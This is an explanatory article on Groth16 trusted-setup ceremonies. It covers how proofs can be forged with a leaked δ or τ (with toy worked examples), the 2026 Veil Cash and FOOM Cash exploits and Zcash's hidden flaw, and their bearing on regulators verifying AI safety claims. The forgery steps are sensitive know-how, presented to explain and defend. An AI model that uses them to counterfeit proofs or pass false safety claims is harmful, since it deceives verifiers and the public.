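Most Groth16 ceremonies follow a protocol that Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers published in 2017. Zcash's previous protocol required participants to commit to their shares in advance and stay available throughout, and a single dropout stopped the ceremony. According to Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, participants in the new protocol can join, contribute once and leave, so their number is practically unlimited.

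The first phase, usually called "powers of tau", builds the universal part of the string. Participants multiply in their shares of τ, α and β without knowing what circuit anyone will use. After this phase, anyone can compute a circuit's bundles by adding and subtracting the published points, without knowing any secret. In the two-gate example, the bundle for *y* needs the point for α(τ − 1), which is the point for ατ minus the point for α.

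The second phase produces δ, which starts at 1. Each participant multiplies the δ point by a share and divides the private bundles and the divisor points by the same share. With the toy values from before (τ = 5, α = 2, β = 4), the bundle for *y* starts at 21. If two participants each choose 3 as their share, the bundle becomes 7 and then 7/3, and δ ends up as 9. The final values match the table that a single trusted person would have computed.

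The secret from either phase is enough to forge proofs, so each phase needs its own honest participant. Some deployments have skipped the second phase. The order also matters, because a new contribution to the first phase changes τ and makes obsolete any second phase that used the old value.

### The closing beacon

The last contributor can try many shares and keep the one that gives a result they like, such as a string whose first bit is 0. To prevent this, Bowe, Gabizon and Miers end each phase with a contribution from a random beacon, a public source whose value nobody can know before an agreed time. For the beacon in Zcash's Sapling upgrade, according to Bottinelli, the organisers named a future Bitcoin block and then applied the hash function SHA-256 to that block's hash 2<sup>42</sup> (about 4.4 trillion) times.

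The beacon adds no secrecy, because its number is public. If all the participants pooled their shares, they could multiply in the beacon's number to get the setup secret and forge proofs. Wang and colleagues write that a secure beacon protects the string even if every participant is malicious, but this can't be true for forgery.

A good beacon is also hard to find, since the miners who produce blocks can influence their hashes. Kohlweiss and colleagues showed that Groth16 doesn't need one. In their model, each phase has at least one honest contribution, and the attacker can choose all the others after seeing the honest ones. The attacker can slightly bias the final string, but the bias doesn't help anyone forge a proof. The result relies on the algebraic group model and an idealised hash function. It also covers older ceremonies that used a beacon, because the beacon can be treated as another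 dishonest participant. The blockchain project Penumbra follows this analysis in its own ceremony, described in its *Groth16 Setup*.

### Ceremonies on record

In October 2016, six people took part in Zcash's first ceremony, which produced parameters for Groth16's predecessor. They used the protocol described in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017). As with Groth16, cheating participants could have made it possible to counterfeit money but could not have exposed anyone's payments.

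According to Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, each participant in the Zcash ceremony bought a new computer, removed its wifi and Bluetooth radios before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. The participants destroyed the machines afterwards. Fortune (2017) describes Zcash's chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, throwing the wreckage into a fire pit. IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, by a journalist whom Zcash invited to watch, reports that the team kept the place, the participants and the software secret until the ceremony was over, but saved the remaining artefacts for later analysis. A critic quoted in CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater* objected that everyone else still had to trust six people.

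Zcash opened up participation in the setup for Sapling, which uses Groth16. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* records 87 contributions to the first phase, between November 2017 and April 2018, and over 90 to the second, which ended in August. Participants used many kinds of hardware and operating systems. One rewrote the software independently in another programming language, and two others took radioactive material up in a plane to generate random numbers.

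Many later projects have taken their first phase from Perpetual Powers of Tau, a ceremony that began in 2019 and has no fixed end. Each project starts from one of the ceremony's contributions and runs only the second phase itself. Tornado Cash, a service for private payments on Ethereum, started from the 30th contribution. Its second phase ran in a web browser, took each contributor about three seconds and collected 1,114 contributions. The software company RISC Zero did the same more recently, with 238 contributions, for a circuit that checks STARK proofs, so that it can issue wrapped proofs.

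The table gives figures from the survey by Wang and colleagues. Data and time are per contributor.

| Ceremony | Contributions | Data | Time | All transcripts still public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash 2016 (earlier proof system) | 6 | 7 GB | 2 days | Yes |
| Zcash Sapling, first phase | 87 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours | Yes |
| Zcash Sapling, second phase | 91 | 741 MB | 40 minutes | Yes |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau | 80 | 97 GB | 24 hours | No |
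| Tornado Cash, second phase | 1,114 | 11 MB | 3 seconds | Yes |
| Filecoin, second phase | 17 | 52 GB | 6 hours | Yes |
| DeGate, second phase | 5 | 370 GB | 14 hours | No |
| RISC Zero, second phase | 238 | 3.5 GB | 25 minutes | Yes |

Ethereum's KZG ceremony was far larger, with 141,416 contributions, but a Groth16 project can't build on its output. KZG is a polynomial commitment scheme that needs only powers of τ, so the resulting string lacks the multiples of α and β, which Groth16 needs.

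Turnout depends heavily on how much work a contribution takes. Tornado Cash received more than a thousand contributions to its ceremony, each of which took a few seconds. DeGate, a cryptocurrency exchange, received only five because each took 14 hours. Contributions for large AI models' circuits would take about as long as DeGate's or longer.

### How much "one honest participant" assumes

Adding participants makes a ceremony safer against an attacker who must corrupt each one separately, but not against a fault in the software they all use. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of corrupting each participant, independently of the others. The chance of corrupting all of them is 1 in 64 with six participants and about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup> with 87. If there is also a 1% chance that a fault in the common software leaks everybody's share, the ceremony fails at least 1% of the time, no matter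 how many people join.

Participants in a ceremony usually run the same software. Wang and colleagues found that many projects documented their ceremonies too poorly for anyone to write an independent version, so participants had to run the organisers' code. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, who took part in Zcash's 2016 ceremony as a sceptic, wrote afterwards that he knew of no independent audit of the process that produced the DVDs every participant used. Honest participants can also misunderstand the software. For example, str4d had planned a reproducible run and learned only later that the software was mixing in random numbers from the operating system. The KZG ceremony is a better model because it had ten separate implementations.

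A single hardware flaw can affect every participant, for example if a popular processor generates predictable random numbers. Bottinelli notes that such a flaw would make the computation worthless even if every participant were honest. Using different kinds of machines, as in the Sapling ceremony, protects against this much better than using many similar ones. Some designers have proposed letting a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, run the setup alone, but researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves.

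A ceremony can have far more contributions than contributors. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Zkopru Trusted Setup Completed* (2021) reports about 5,150 contributions across 16 circuits from 369 individuals, and most ceremonies can't rule out that one person used many names. Fake participants do no direct harm because they can't undo an honest contribution, but they make the total meaningless as evidence. A coordinator who controls the queue could also fill it with fakes while turning real volunteers away. One known participant with a reason to be suspicious of the organisers therefore gives an outsider better evidence than a thousand anonymous entries.

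Participants can fail to delete their share without any bad intent. Bottinelli explains that a variable's value usually stays in memory after a program finishes with it, and that some compilers remove the instruction to erase it because the program never uses the variable again. Contributing from a browser is easy but gives participants less control over the memory. A court or an intelligence agency could also order a participant to keep their share, and the contribution would look no different. The 2017 protocol reduces this exposure because participants hold a share only during their own turn. Wang and colleagues recommend spreading participants across countries so that nobody can physically reach them all.

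A verifier that contributes to both phases, as a regulator might, can rely on deleting its own secret instead of trusting a stranger to delete theirs. It must still trust its own software and the protocol. The protocol failed in Zcash's first ceremony. Because of the error in the underlying paper, the participants computed and published extra points that would let someone turn one valid proof into false ones, even if all six participants had deleted their secrets. According to Wang and colleagues, Zcash's engineers discovered the problem in March 2018, quietly took the transcripts offline, and disclosed it only in February 2019, after the network had moved to the Sapling parameters.

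### What an auditor can learn from a transcript

A transcript contains the evidence for each contribution, and usually the files as well. An auditor can use it to confirm that each contribution built on the previous one, that the organisers applied the announced beacon, and that the final string has the right form. An auditor who also has the circuit can recompute its bundles from the first-phase points and confirm that the second phase was for that circuit. The verification key alone isn't enough for this check. RISC Zero's *Trusted Setup Security* explains how outsiders can run such a check and notes that it can expose someone who passes off a malicious verifier as RISC Zero's.

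Contributors can confirm that the final parameters include their share by looking for the hash that their own software printed. Kohlweiss and colleagues show that an auditor who trusts one particular contributor need only verify the chain from that contribution onwards.

Checking the transcript can't establish who took part, whether their shares were random, or whether they kept them secret. A string from 87 strangers would pass the same checks as a string from one person using 87 names. Todd told his readers that he could never prove to them that the six participants had not colluded. The transcript can't establish deletion either, since anyone can copy digital data before erasing it, though Wang and colleagues mention that quantum techniques could in theory prove deletion in some settings. Photographs, witness reports and burnt laptops are weaker evidence about the same events, and they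 don't rule out a copy.

Some transcripts are also no longer public for 15 of the 39 entries in the survey by Wang and colleagues, and some projects have not even kept the final result. A safety claim may need checking many years later, so whoever relies on the claim should keep a copy of the transcript.

### The cost of a new circuit

When a circuit changes, a project with a shared first phase has to repeat only the second. Wang and colleagues cite measurements from the 2017 paper in which the second phase ran four times faster and needed a third of the data. Each repetition still needs software, a coordinator, volunteers and someone to check the result. Volunteers may also lose interest. ZKP2P, a payment project, had 25 contributions to its first ceremony and only 8 to the one for version 2.4, although the later ceremony also involved twice as much data.

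Circuits for AI could also outgrow the shared first phase. According to *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (Carolino, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2026), a proof that a diagnosis came from a particular approved medical AI model needs more than 2<sup>30</sup> constraints (about a billion equations). Perpetual Powers of Tau supports at most 2<sup>28</sup>. Unless the designer split such a proof into smaller ones, the developer would need a new first phase too, and each contributor would have to handle roughly four times the 97 GB that the perpetual ceremony requires. Filecoin, a storage network, spent two months on a first phase for circuits of up to 130 million constraints, about an eighth of 2<sup>30</sup>.

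### Universal setups

PLONK and Marlin, two proof systems from 2019, remove the second phase. Their reference string depends only on the maximum circuit size, and anyone can use it to compute the verification key for a new circuit. A regulator could therefore change the grading program and generate a new key without anyone supplying a new secret. Mirage, a modification of Groth16, also has a universal reference string.

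Systems such as PLONK and Marlin do not need circuit-specific secrets because they test the polynomials at a public point generated by a hash function. This makes their proofs longer. Wang and colleagues list seven curve points and seven field elements for a PLONK proof, and thirteen curve points and eight field elements for a Marlin proof, compared with three curve points for Groth16.

The reference strings of PLONK and Marlin are also updatable, so anyone can add a contribution at any time. A sceptic who distrusts everyone in the original ceremony can multiply in their own share, and verifiers who adopt the new string can then also rely on the sceptic having deleted that share.

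In PLONK and Marlin, τ must still stay secret to keep the prover's commitments binding. Someone who knows τ can open a commitment to a different polynomial and so prove false statements. Every circuit that uses the string depends on the same τ, so one leak would undermine all of them. In Groth16, a leaked δ affects only one circuit, but a leaked first-phase secret affects every project that used the same first phase without adding its own honest contribution.

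## What a compromised setup lets a forger do

Someone who knows δ can forge a proof of any claim about any model by multiplying one curve point by one number, without having the weights or prompts or running the circuit. Someone who knows τ but not δ can forge an equally convincing proof with slightly more arithmetic.

### Forging a proof with δ

The verifier accepts a Groth16 proof if the hidden numbers satisfy *AB* = αβ + vk<sub>x</sub>γ + *C*δ. Many setups leave γ at 1, so vk<sub>x</sub> stands by itself. The forger copies the points for α and β out of the verification key and sends them as *A* and *B*. Now *AB* equals αβ, and the rest of the equation has to come to zero:

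vk<sub>x</sub> + *C*δ = 0, so *C* = −vk<sub>x</sub>/δ

The forger can compute the point vk<sub>x</sub> as the verifier does, from the verification key and the public values. The forger doesn't need to know the number hidden inside the point, because multiplying the point by −1/δ also multiplies that number by −1/δ. An honest prover can't do this because it doesn't know δ.

For example, take the finite field with 101 elements, and suppose that vk<sub>x</sub> hides 4 and δ is 11. In this field −1/11 is 55, because 55 · 11 = 605, one less than 6 · 101. The forger adds up 55 copies of vk<sub>x</sub> to get *C*, which hides 55 · 4 = 220, or 18 after subtracting 2 · 101. The verifier's sum is then 4 + 18 · 11 = 202 = 2 · 101, which is zero in this field, so the proof passes. For a different claim, where vk<sub>x</sub> hides 7, 55 copies give a *C* that hides 82, and the sum is 7 + 82 · 11 = 909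 = 9 · 101, which is also zero.

Keeping γ secret, as Groth's paper does, blocks this shortcut but doesn't prevent forgery. In the two-gate example, the false claim *z* = 80 left a remainder of τ − 1, which a cheating prover could cover up only by adding (τ − 1)/δ to *C*. Someone who knows δ simply subtracts *G* from τ*G* and divides the result by δ. With the toy values from before (τ = 5, α = 2, β = 4, γ = 6, δ = 9), *C* goes up from 63 to 63 + 4/9, and the check comes out right for the false claim:

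29 · 31 = 2 · 4 + (80 · 2/3) · 6 + (63 + 4/9) · 9 = 8 + 320 + 571 = 899

### Forging a proof with τ

A forger who knows τ but not δ can still compute the same point. The setup publishes a point for the divisor, which hides *t*(τ)/δ. The forger knows that τ is 5, and so calculates that the remainder τ − 1 is 4 and that *t*(τ) is 12. One third of the divisor point therefore hides the missing (τ − 1)/δ, and the forged proof is again (29, 31, 63 + 4/9).

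Neither phase of a ceremony can make up for a failure in the other. A first phase with a thousand honest participants doesn't help if the second phase has only three participants and they all conspire. If each phase independently has a 1% chance of failing, the setup has almost a 2% chance of failing.

### Veil Cash and FOOM Cash

In February 2026, forgers emptied the contracts of two blockchain projects without knowing any secret. Both projects had built their verifiers with snarkjs and skipped phase two, which left δ equal to γ. The forger's equation then reduces to vk<sub>x</sub> + *C* = 0, so *C* = −vk<sub>x</sub>. The guide in iden3's *snarkjs* repository warns users not to put a key into production without at least one phase-two contribution. Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the omission, because honest proofs also pass under a broken key.

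Veil Cash ran a privacy pool on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Users deposited 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and later withdrew it to another address by proving that one of the deposits was theirs. According to *Default Settings*, an article on Rekt, a site that chronicles cryptocurrency losses, somebody made 29 withdrawals in a single transaction around 20 February, taking 2.9 ETH (about $5,000) without having deposited anything. Each withdrawal needed a new serial number, meant to stop people from withdrawing the same deposit twice, and the forger made up all 29.

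The security firm Decurity then took 2.025 ETH out of Veil's remaining pools before anyone else could, and returned it. The original forger also returned the 2.9 ETH, for unknown reasons. zkSecurity gives the loss as 5 ETH in one place and 2.9 ETH in another; the larger figure is roughly the sum of the theft and the rescue.

FOOM Cash, a lottery with private withdrawals on Ethereum and Base, had the same fault and held far more money. On 26 February, a zkSecurity team member known as duha emptied the Base contract with ten forged withdrawals, and Decurity emptied the Ethereum one with thirty. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* recounts the aftermath. FOOM Cash had publicly offered the tokens on Base to anyone whose code could take them, with no other conditions. It then asked duha to return 90%, but backed down after a public argument, and duha kept $320,000. Decurity had returned $1.84 million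 within hours, and FOOM Cash paid it a $100,000 fee.

Published figures for the FOOM Cash incident range from $1.4 million to $2.26 million. The sources agree on the quantity, about 24.3 trillion FOOM tokens, but not on its value. zkSecurity put it at $1.4 million to $1.5 million. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) counted $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base. An early alert from another security firm, CertiK, put the total at about $1.8 million. The $2.26 million figure is the sum of the money returned, the bounty and the fee.

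QuillAudits and FOOM Cash give similar figures for Base, so the gap between them comes from Ethereum, where FOOM Cash's figures imply a token price about a third higher than on Base. The project permanently lost only the $420,000 in bounty and fee, which MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, also lists in its news coverage.

zkSecurity says the bounty had been open since June 2025, with about $500,000 on offer. For eight months, anyone could have noticed the two equal points in the public verification key and claimed the money. A long period without a known attack is therefore poor evidence that a verifier is sound, even when an attacker stands to gain a lot.

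Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash's code but missed the fault because the verifier was outside the scope of its audit. zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, since projects often don't show auditors how they deploy their software. It now intends to insist on seeing how they do so. It also asked another firm, Dedaub, to scan many Ethereum-type blockchains for verifiers with the same fault. The scan found none with significant funds or recent activity, although some public code that developers might copy still contained the fault.

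By late March 2026 a contributor had proposed a safeguard for snarkjs. The tool would refuse to export a verification key in which γ and δ are equal, and would reject any proof checked against such a key. Version 0.7.6, which Snyk's *snarkjs vulnerabilities* dates to 12 January 2026, came out before the exploits and so lacks this protection. The safeguard also can't repair verifiers already running on a blockchain, and it catches only setups where the phase two contribution was forgotten. If one person ran phase two alone and kept δ, the two points would differ and the check would pass.

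### Zcash's extra points

The participants in Zcash's first ceremony followed every step, but the earlier proof system's design had them publish extra points that made forgery possible. In *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, Gabizon (2019) showed that these points let anyone with a valid proof for one set of public values turn it into a proof for any other set. In the regulator's case, anyone holding an honest proof about a harmless model could turn it into a proof about any other model.

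The dangerous points were in the ceremony transcript, which the company had published soon after the launch, not in the key files that Zcash's software used. An auditor checking the transcript would have found that everyone had followed the protocol. According to Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019), the original paper had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on the proof for a similar system. In 2015 a Microsoft researcher found a different mistake in the paper but missed this one, and Zcash's own team also missed it when they tried to write a security proof.

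Ariel Gabizon, then a cryptographer at the company, found the flaw on 1 March 2018, the night before he was due to speak about the ceremony. For the next eight months only four people knew about it, and they told everyone else that the missing transcript had been lost by accident. Gabizon suggested an emergency switch to new parameters, but the group chose to hide the fix in the Sapling upgrade of 28 October. Before telling the public, the company warned two other affected projects but did not say what the flaw was.

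The company thinks no one exploited the flaw, partly because so few people had the skill to find it. It also monitored the total amount of money in the hidden part of the currency. Outsiders can't see individual hidden payments, but they can see how much money goes in and out. If more came out than had gone in, they would know that someone had counterfeited money.

This test misses any fraud smaller than the pool. Suppose users have paid in a million coins, and a forger creates 100,000 more and withdraws them. The recorded balance is still 900,000 coins, so nothing looks wrong until the honest owners try to withdraw the last 100,000. The company also looked for a particular trace that an attack might have left on the blockchain and found none, which makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule one out.

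### A forged safety claim

Suppose the developer in the running example has obtained δ. Its model gave 900 harmful answers to the 10,000 prompts, and the limit is 100. The developer computes vk<sub>x</sub> from the two commitments and the limit, then sends the regulator a forged proof that the count is at most 100. It could do the same for a model it had never run, or use a random number in place of the commitment to the weights. A genuine proof about a large model takes a great deal of computing, while a forged one takes a fraction of a second, so a careful forger would delay sending it to avoid suspicion.

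The simplest forgery is easy to spot, because *A* and *B* are copies of two points in the verification key. But a forger can randomise a false proof just as an honest prover randomises a true one. With *r* = 1 and *s* = 2, the genuine proof of 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 became (38, 49, 170). The same *r* and *s* turn the forgery for 80 into (38, 49, 170 + 4/9), which also passes. The regulator sees only the points, not the numbers inside them, and randomised forgeries have the same distribution as genuine proofs. The regulator therefore cannot distinguish the two by inspecting the proof or running statistical tests.

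A forged proof leaves the same kind of entry in the regulator's log as an honest one: a statement, a proof and the result "accepted". The ceremony transcript doesn't show whether the secret has leaked.

Security firms noticed the FOOM Cash fraud the same day because money was missing, and Zcash could at least monitor its total number of coins. A false safety claim leaves no similar loss or total to check. The public may see harmful answers from the model, but the regulator allowed for some, and scattered complaints aren't enough to tell whether the rate is 1% or 9%. If the claim concerns something rare, such as help with building a biological weapon, the first visible sign could be the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

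When a leak comes to light, it makes every proof under the same key suspect. The regulator usually won't know when the forger got the secret. If a participant in the ceremony kept it, false proofs were possible from the first day. Reliable timestamps can preserve trust in older proofs only if the secret became available after they were made, for example because someone later broke the elliptic curve. Everyone who uses the same circuit uses the same key, so one company's forgery also casts doubt on its competitors' genuine proofs.

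The circuit in the example proves only that a model passed. If it instead published the exact number of harmful answers, an outsider with the secret could also forge a proof that a competitor's model gave 5,000 of them. The competitor might then have to open its records to disprove the claim.

### The weights can stay secret

Even a dishonest setup doesn't expose the weights, as long as the reference string passes a public consistency check. According to Fuchsbauer's *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, before making a proof the developer has to confirm that none of the secret numbers is zero, that the powers of τ are consistent, and that the bundles and the verification key match the circuit. The developer can do all of these checks using only pairings.

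Fuchsbauer's proof assumes that nobody can produce points hiding 1, τ and τ² without knowing τ. Whoever made a string that passes the checks must therefore know τ and, by a similar argument, δ. Those two numbers are enough to simulate the developer's proof, so that person can't learn anything about the weights from the real one.

The checks protect only the prover. Parameters like FOOM Cash's, with γ and δ both at their default value, would pass them all.

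Developers should still check the setup parameters before making a proof with them. Fuchsbauer describes a scheme in which a seller offers the solution to a puzzle and proves that it is correct before the buyer pays. The buyer generates the parameters, because the seller has a reason to forge a proof. Campanelli, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Nizzardo found that a dishonest buyer could choose parameters that made the seller's proof leak information about the solution. The scheme's software used an older proof system than Groth16, but a regulator that runs a setup alone is in the same position as the buyer.

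### Checking and replacing the key

The easiest remedy is to check the verification key before accepting any proof. The regulator should confirm that γ and δ differ, and that the key in its software is the one the ceremony produced. snarkjs has a command that compares a key file with the circuit, the first-phase file and the recorded contributions. The regulator should also try to forge a proof. QuillAudits published a command that sent a forged proof to FOOM Cash's verifier, which returned "true". A test like this would have exposed the fault before anyone deposited money. None of these checks can reveal whether somebody kept a copy of the secret.

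After a leak, the regulator needs a new key. If only δ leaked, one honest contribution to phase two is enough. If τ leaked, phase one needs an honest contribution, and every circuit that depended on the old phase one needs a new phase two.

Everybody who checks proofs must also stop using the old key. Zcash could switch its whole network at an agreed block, but a court or foreign authority with an old copy of the regulator's key would keep accepting forgeries until somebody told it to stop. A public list of valid keys and their expiry dates would reduce this risk, but only for verifiers who consult it.

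Announcing a fault like FOOM Cash's or Zcash's can make the problem worse, because anyone who understands the announcement can exploit it. If one person holds a leaked δ, a warning doesn't help anyone else to forge. FOOM Cash lost its tokens about six days after Veil Cash did, once a working example was public. Zcash kept its fault secret for months, during which people went on relying on a broken system. A regulator can more easily stop accepting proofs under the old key when it announces the fault, because safety approvals can usually be paused for a month, while payments can't easily be.

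### Finding out which old claims were true

A new key protects only future claims. To check old claims, the regulator can ask each developer to prove the same statement again under the new key. The developer needs the original weights, the prompts, the settings that fixed the model's random choices, and the random numbers behind both commitments. The commitments in the example are hashes, which don't depend on the setup secret, so they still bind the developer. A developer whose model failed the test therefore can't produce a valid new proof. The test is still fair even though the developer has known the prompts for years, because the developer committed to the weights before seeing the prompts.

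All this works only if the developer has kept the data. Storage is cheap, since a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. The computing is expensive, and many developers might have to repeat their largest proofs at the same time. Some will say that they have deleted the weights, and the regulator can't tell whether a developer who says this is honest or forged the original proof. The rules should therefore require developers to keep the data for as long as anyone relies on the claim, and let the claim lapse if they can't prove it again.

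Spot checks don't depend on any proof system. The regulator can send new prompts to the public version of the model and count the harmful answers. Suppose it uses 500 prompts and investigates if 11 or more answers are harmful. A model with a true rate of 3% would fail this check nearly nine times out of ten, while one with a rate of 1% would fail once or twice in a hundred. But telling a rate of 1.2% from 1% with the same reliability takes about 30,000 prompts. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer that forged a proof for a very bad model, but much worse at catching one whose model is only slightly over the limit.

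The regulator's questions test whatever model answers them, which need not be the one behind the commitment. A developer willing to forge a proof might also recognise the regulator's account and send its questions to a safer model. The regulator can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts, or by sending an inspector to the developer's premises to hash the weights and rerun the test. An inspection would settle the matter without any cryptographic setup, but the developer would have to give an outsider access to the weights, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

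## Who must take part in a setup before a regulator can rely on it

To forge a Groth16 proof, someone needs every participant's share from at least one of the two setup phases. A verifier can rely on the reference string if it trusts at least one participant in each phase to have picked a random share and deleted it. Verifiers can trust different participants, so the same setup may be enough for one and not for another. A verifier that contributed to both phases only has to trust itself.

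Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, doubt that multi-party setups help much. They ask which parties would run one and why anyone should trust them, given that companies have helped the US National Security Agency weaken cryptography, willingly or under court order. A verifier that adds its own share doesn't need to trust the other participants, even if they are all working against it.

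### Four ways to run a setup

The table applies this rule to four possible setups. In each case, the participants contribute to both phases, and anyone who steals all their shares can also forge proofs.

| Participants | Who could forge a proof | Who can rely on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The developer | People who would have taken the developer's word anyway |
| The regulator alone | The regulator | The regulator, and people who trust it not to forge or leak |
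| The developer and the regulator | The two together | The regulator, and people who trust either of them |
| Three rival states | All three together | Each of the states, and people who trust at least one of them |

If the developer runs the setup alone, the proof can still catch honest mistakes, because ordinary proving software can't produce a proof of a false count. But the proof offers no protection against a developer that wants to cheat.

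A regulator that runs the setup alone can believe the proofs it receives, but the public has to trust that the regulator didn't forge a proof to approve a favoured company's model, and that nobody copied the setup's secret. Such a proof is much like the transcript of an interactive proof, which convinces only the verifier who took part.

If the regulator and the developer both contribute, the regulator's assurance is as good as before, and the developer gains assurance that the regulator can no longer fabricate a proof that the developer's model did badly. Outsiders still have to consider whether the two might collude, which is a reasonable worry when a regulator depends on the industry for staff and expertise. A contribution from a court or a consumer group would reassure anyone who trusts that body.

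Suppose three rival states agree to limit dangerous AI models and want to check one another's claims. None would accept a string that another had made, and the history of Dual EC shows why. Dual EC was a random number generator designed by the NSA, with two elliptic-curve points, *P* and *Q*, as public parameters. Anyone who knew the number *s* for which *P* = *sQ* could predict the generator's output. As Bellare and colleagues recount, the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", and the generator became an American and international standard. Later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it was part of an NSA effort to subvert standards.

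If all three states contribute, each knows the other two can't forge a proof even by pooling their shares. A state that later publishes its own share, perhaps to disown an inconvenient proof, destroys only its own assurance, and the other two would have no reason to doubt that proof. Each state still needs software it has written or inspected itself, and all three must agree on the circuit and the elliptic curve.

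The states could avoid working together by each running a separate setup. The developer would then have to make three proofs of the same claim, one for each state, which would take three times as much computation.

### Security under a malicious setup

The usual definitions of soundness and zero knowledge assume that somebody generated the reference string honestly. Bellare and colleagues define what it would mean for each property to survive when the attacker generates the string:

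- Subversion soundness means that an attacker who chooses the string still can't find a false statement and a proof of it that the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Subversion zero knowledge means that for every efficient program that generates a string, there is a simulator that can imitate the string, the program's random choices and the proofs, all without a witness. No efficient observer can tell the imitation from the real thing, so whoever made the string learns nothing from a real proof beyond the truth of the statement.
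- Subversion witness indistinguishability is weaker. If several witnesses would make the statement true, whoever made the string can't tell which one the prover used.

It matters which properties a system can have together, because each is easy to get by itself. For example, a prover can rule out cheating by sending the witness itself, or reveal nothing by sending an empty message.

| With an honest string | With a malicious string | Possible? |
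|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Soundness | No, except for statements the verifier could settle alone |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong assumption about what an attacker must know |
| Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Yes, under a standard assumption |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Yes, if any system has the two properties in the first column |

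The impossibility result follows from the simulator that zero knowledge requires. An attacker can run the simulator, publish the string it generates and keep the matching secret. That secret lets the attacker prove false statements, and nobody would notice, because a simulated string has to look like an honestly generated one.

Therefore, no improved version of Groth16 can protect a regulator against a string made entirely by people it distrusts. (zk-STARKs avoid this problem because nobody gets to choose their parameters.) The combination in the third row wouldn't be enough either, because it guarantees only ordinary soundness, and a claim about hashed weights requires knowledge soundness.

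### What the developer has to check

Groth16 achieves the combination in the second row. In 2018, Fuchsbauer proved that unmodified Groth16 has subversion zero knowledge if the prover first checks the string. He also proved subversion zero knowledge for four other SNARKs, though the one behind the original Zcash needed four extra points in its string. *On Subversion-Resistant SNARKs* reaches a similar result for a slightly modified Groth16.

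The developer has to run five checks, which need only public points and pairings:

1. The base points *G* and *H* are not zero, and neither are the numbers α, β, γ, δ and *t*(τ).
2. The points for the powers of τ hide successive powers of one number, and the two groups agree on that number.
3. The points for β hide the same number in both groups, and so do the points for δ.
4. Each private bundle and divisor point matches the circuit.
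5. The verification key matches the circuit and the other points.

In the two-gate example, the bundle for *y* hides 7/3 and δ is 9, so pairing the two gives 21. The developer can work out from the circuit that the result should be β(τ − 1) + α(τ − 1) + (2 − τ), which here is 16 + 8 − 3 = 21. The developer can check that the two match without learning any of the secret numbers.

A developer that skipped the checks could give away its weights. Suppose a dishonest regulator sets δ to 0 and τ to 1, the label of the first gate. The prover normally adds *r*δ to disguise *A*, but *r*δ is now zero. At τ = 1, the polynomial *u* equals the first gate's left input, *x*, so *A* = (α + *x*)*G* = (2 + 3)*G* = 5*G*. The regulator knows α, so it subtracts 2*G* to get 3*G*, then compares this with *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on until a match reveals *x*.

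The same trick works on a language model. If a gate's left input is an 8-bit weight, the regulator has only 256 values to try. The proof wouldn't pass verification, but the regulator would already have the curve point it wanted. This string fails the first check on two counts, because both δ and *t*(τ) are zero.

If the string passes all five checks, *r*δ and *s*δ make *A* and *B* uniformly random, and the verification equation leaves only one possible *C*. The proof therefore has the same distribution whichever valid witness the developer used. This property is subversion witness indistinguishability, and it holds here without any unproven assumption. It doesn't protect the solution to a puzzle that has only one, because the developer could not have used any other witness. It is more useful for a commitment made by hashing the weights with a long random number. In principle, such a commitment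 could open to almost any weights, although nobody can feasibly find a second opening. So even a regulator with unlimited computing power couldn't use the proof to tell which of the many possible sets of passing weights the developer used.

Full subversion zero knowledge also requires assuming that whoever made the string knows τ. Fuchsbauer supports this assumption with a proof in a version of the generic group model where the attacker can hash strings to curve points.

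### Letting a latecomer join

If a fourth state joins the agreement a year later and trusts none of the first three, it has to contribute to both phases. This means all four states have to repeat phase two for every circuit.

An updatable reference string, like those of PLONK and Marlin, avoids this. Kohlweiss and colleagues credit the idea to Groth, Kohlweiss, Maller, Meiklejohn and Miers, who built a SNARK with such a string in 2018. Each updater supplies evidence that the update was done correctly, and the new string is sound if the old one was sound or the updater was honest.

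Groth16 can't have a fully updatable string because each of its bundles hides a sum of several terms. Anyone who could update τ inside the sum could also work out the terms separately, which would break Groth16's soundness. The 2018 system therefore puts only single powers and products in its universal string, but the string grows with the square of the circuit's size. Sonic, PLONK and Marlin later made updatable systems more efficient, though Kohlweiss and colleagues note that they remain less efficient than Groth16.

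An update protects only proofs made after it. The fourth state still can't rely on last year's proofs, so the developers have to prove those claims again under the new string. The other states must also adopt the new string, or the developers will have to make separate proofs for the old and new members.

### When the company making the claim runs the setup

Cryptocurrency exchanges provide a real example of a claimant in control of its own setup. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, several others began publishing "proofs of reserves", which are meant to show that they hold enough to repay their customers. Binance, the largest exchange, added zk-SNARKs to its system in February 2023. An exchange could make its debts look smaller by inventing customers with negative balances, so Binance's circuit checks that no customer's net balance is negative and that the balances add up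 to the published totals. The balances are the leaves of a hash tree, and customers can separately check that the tree includes their account.

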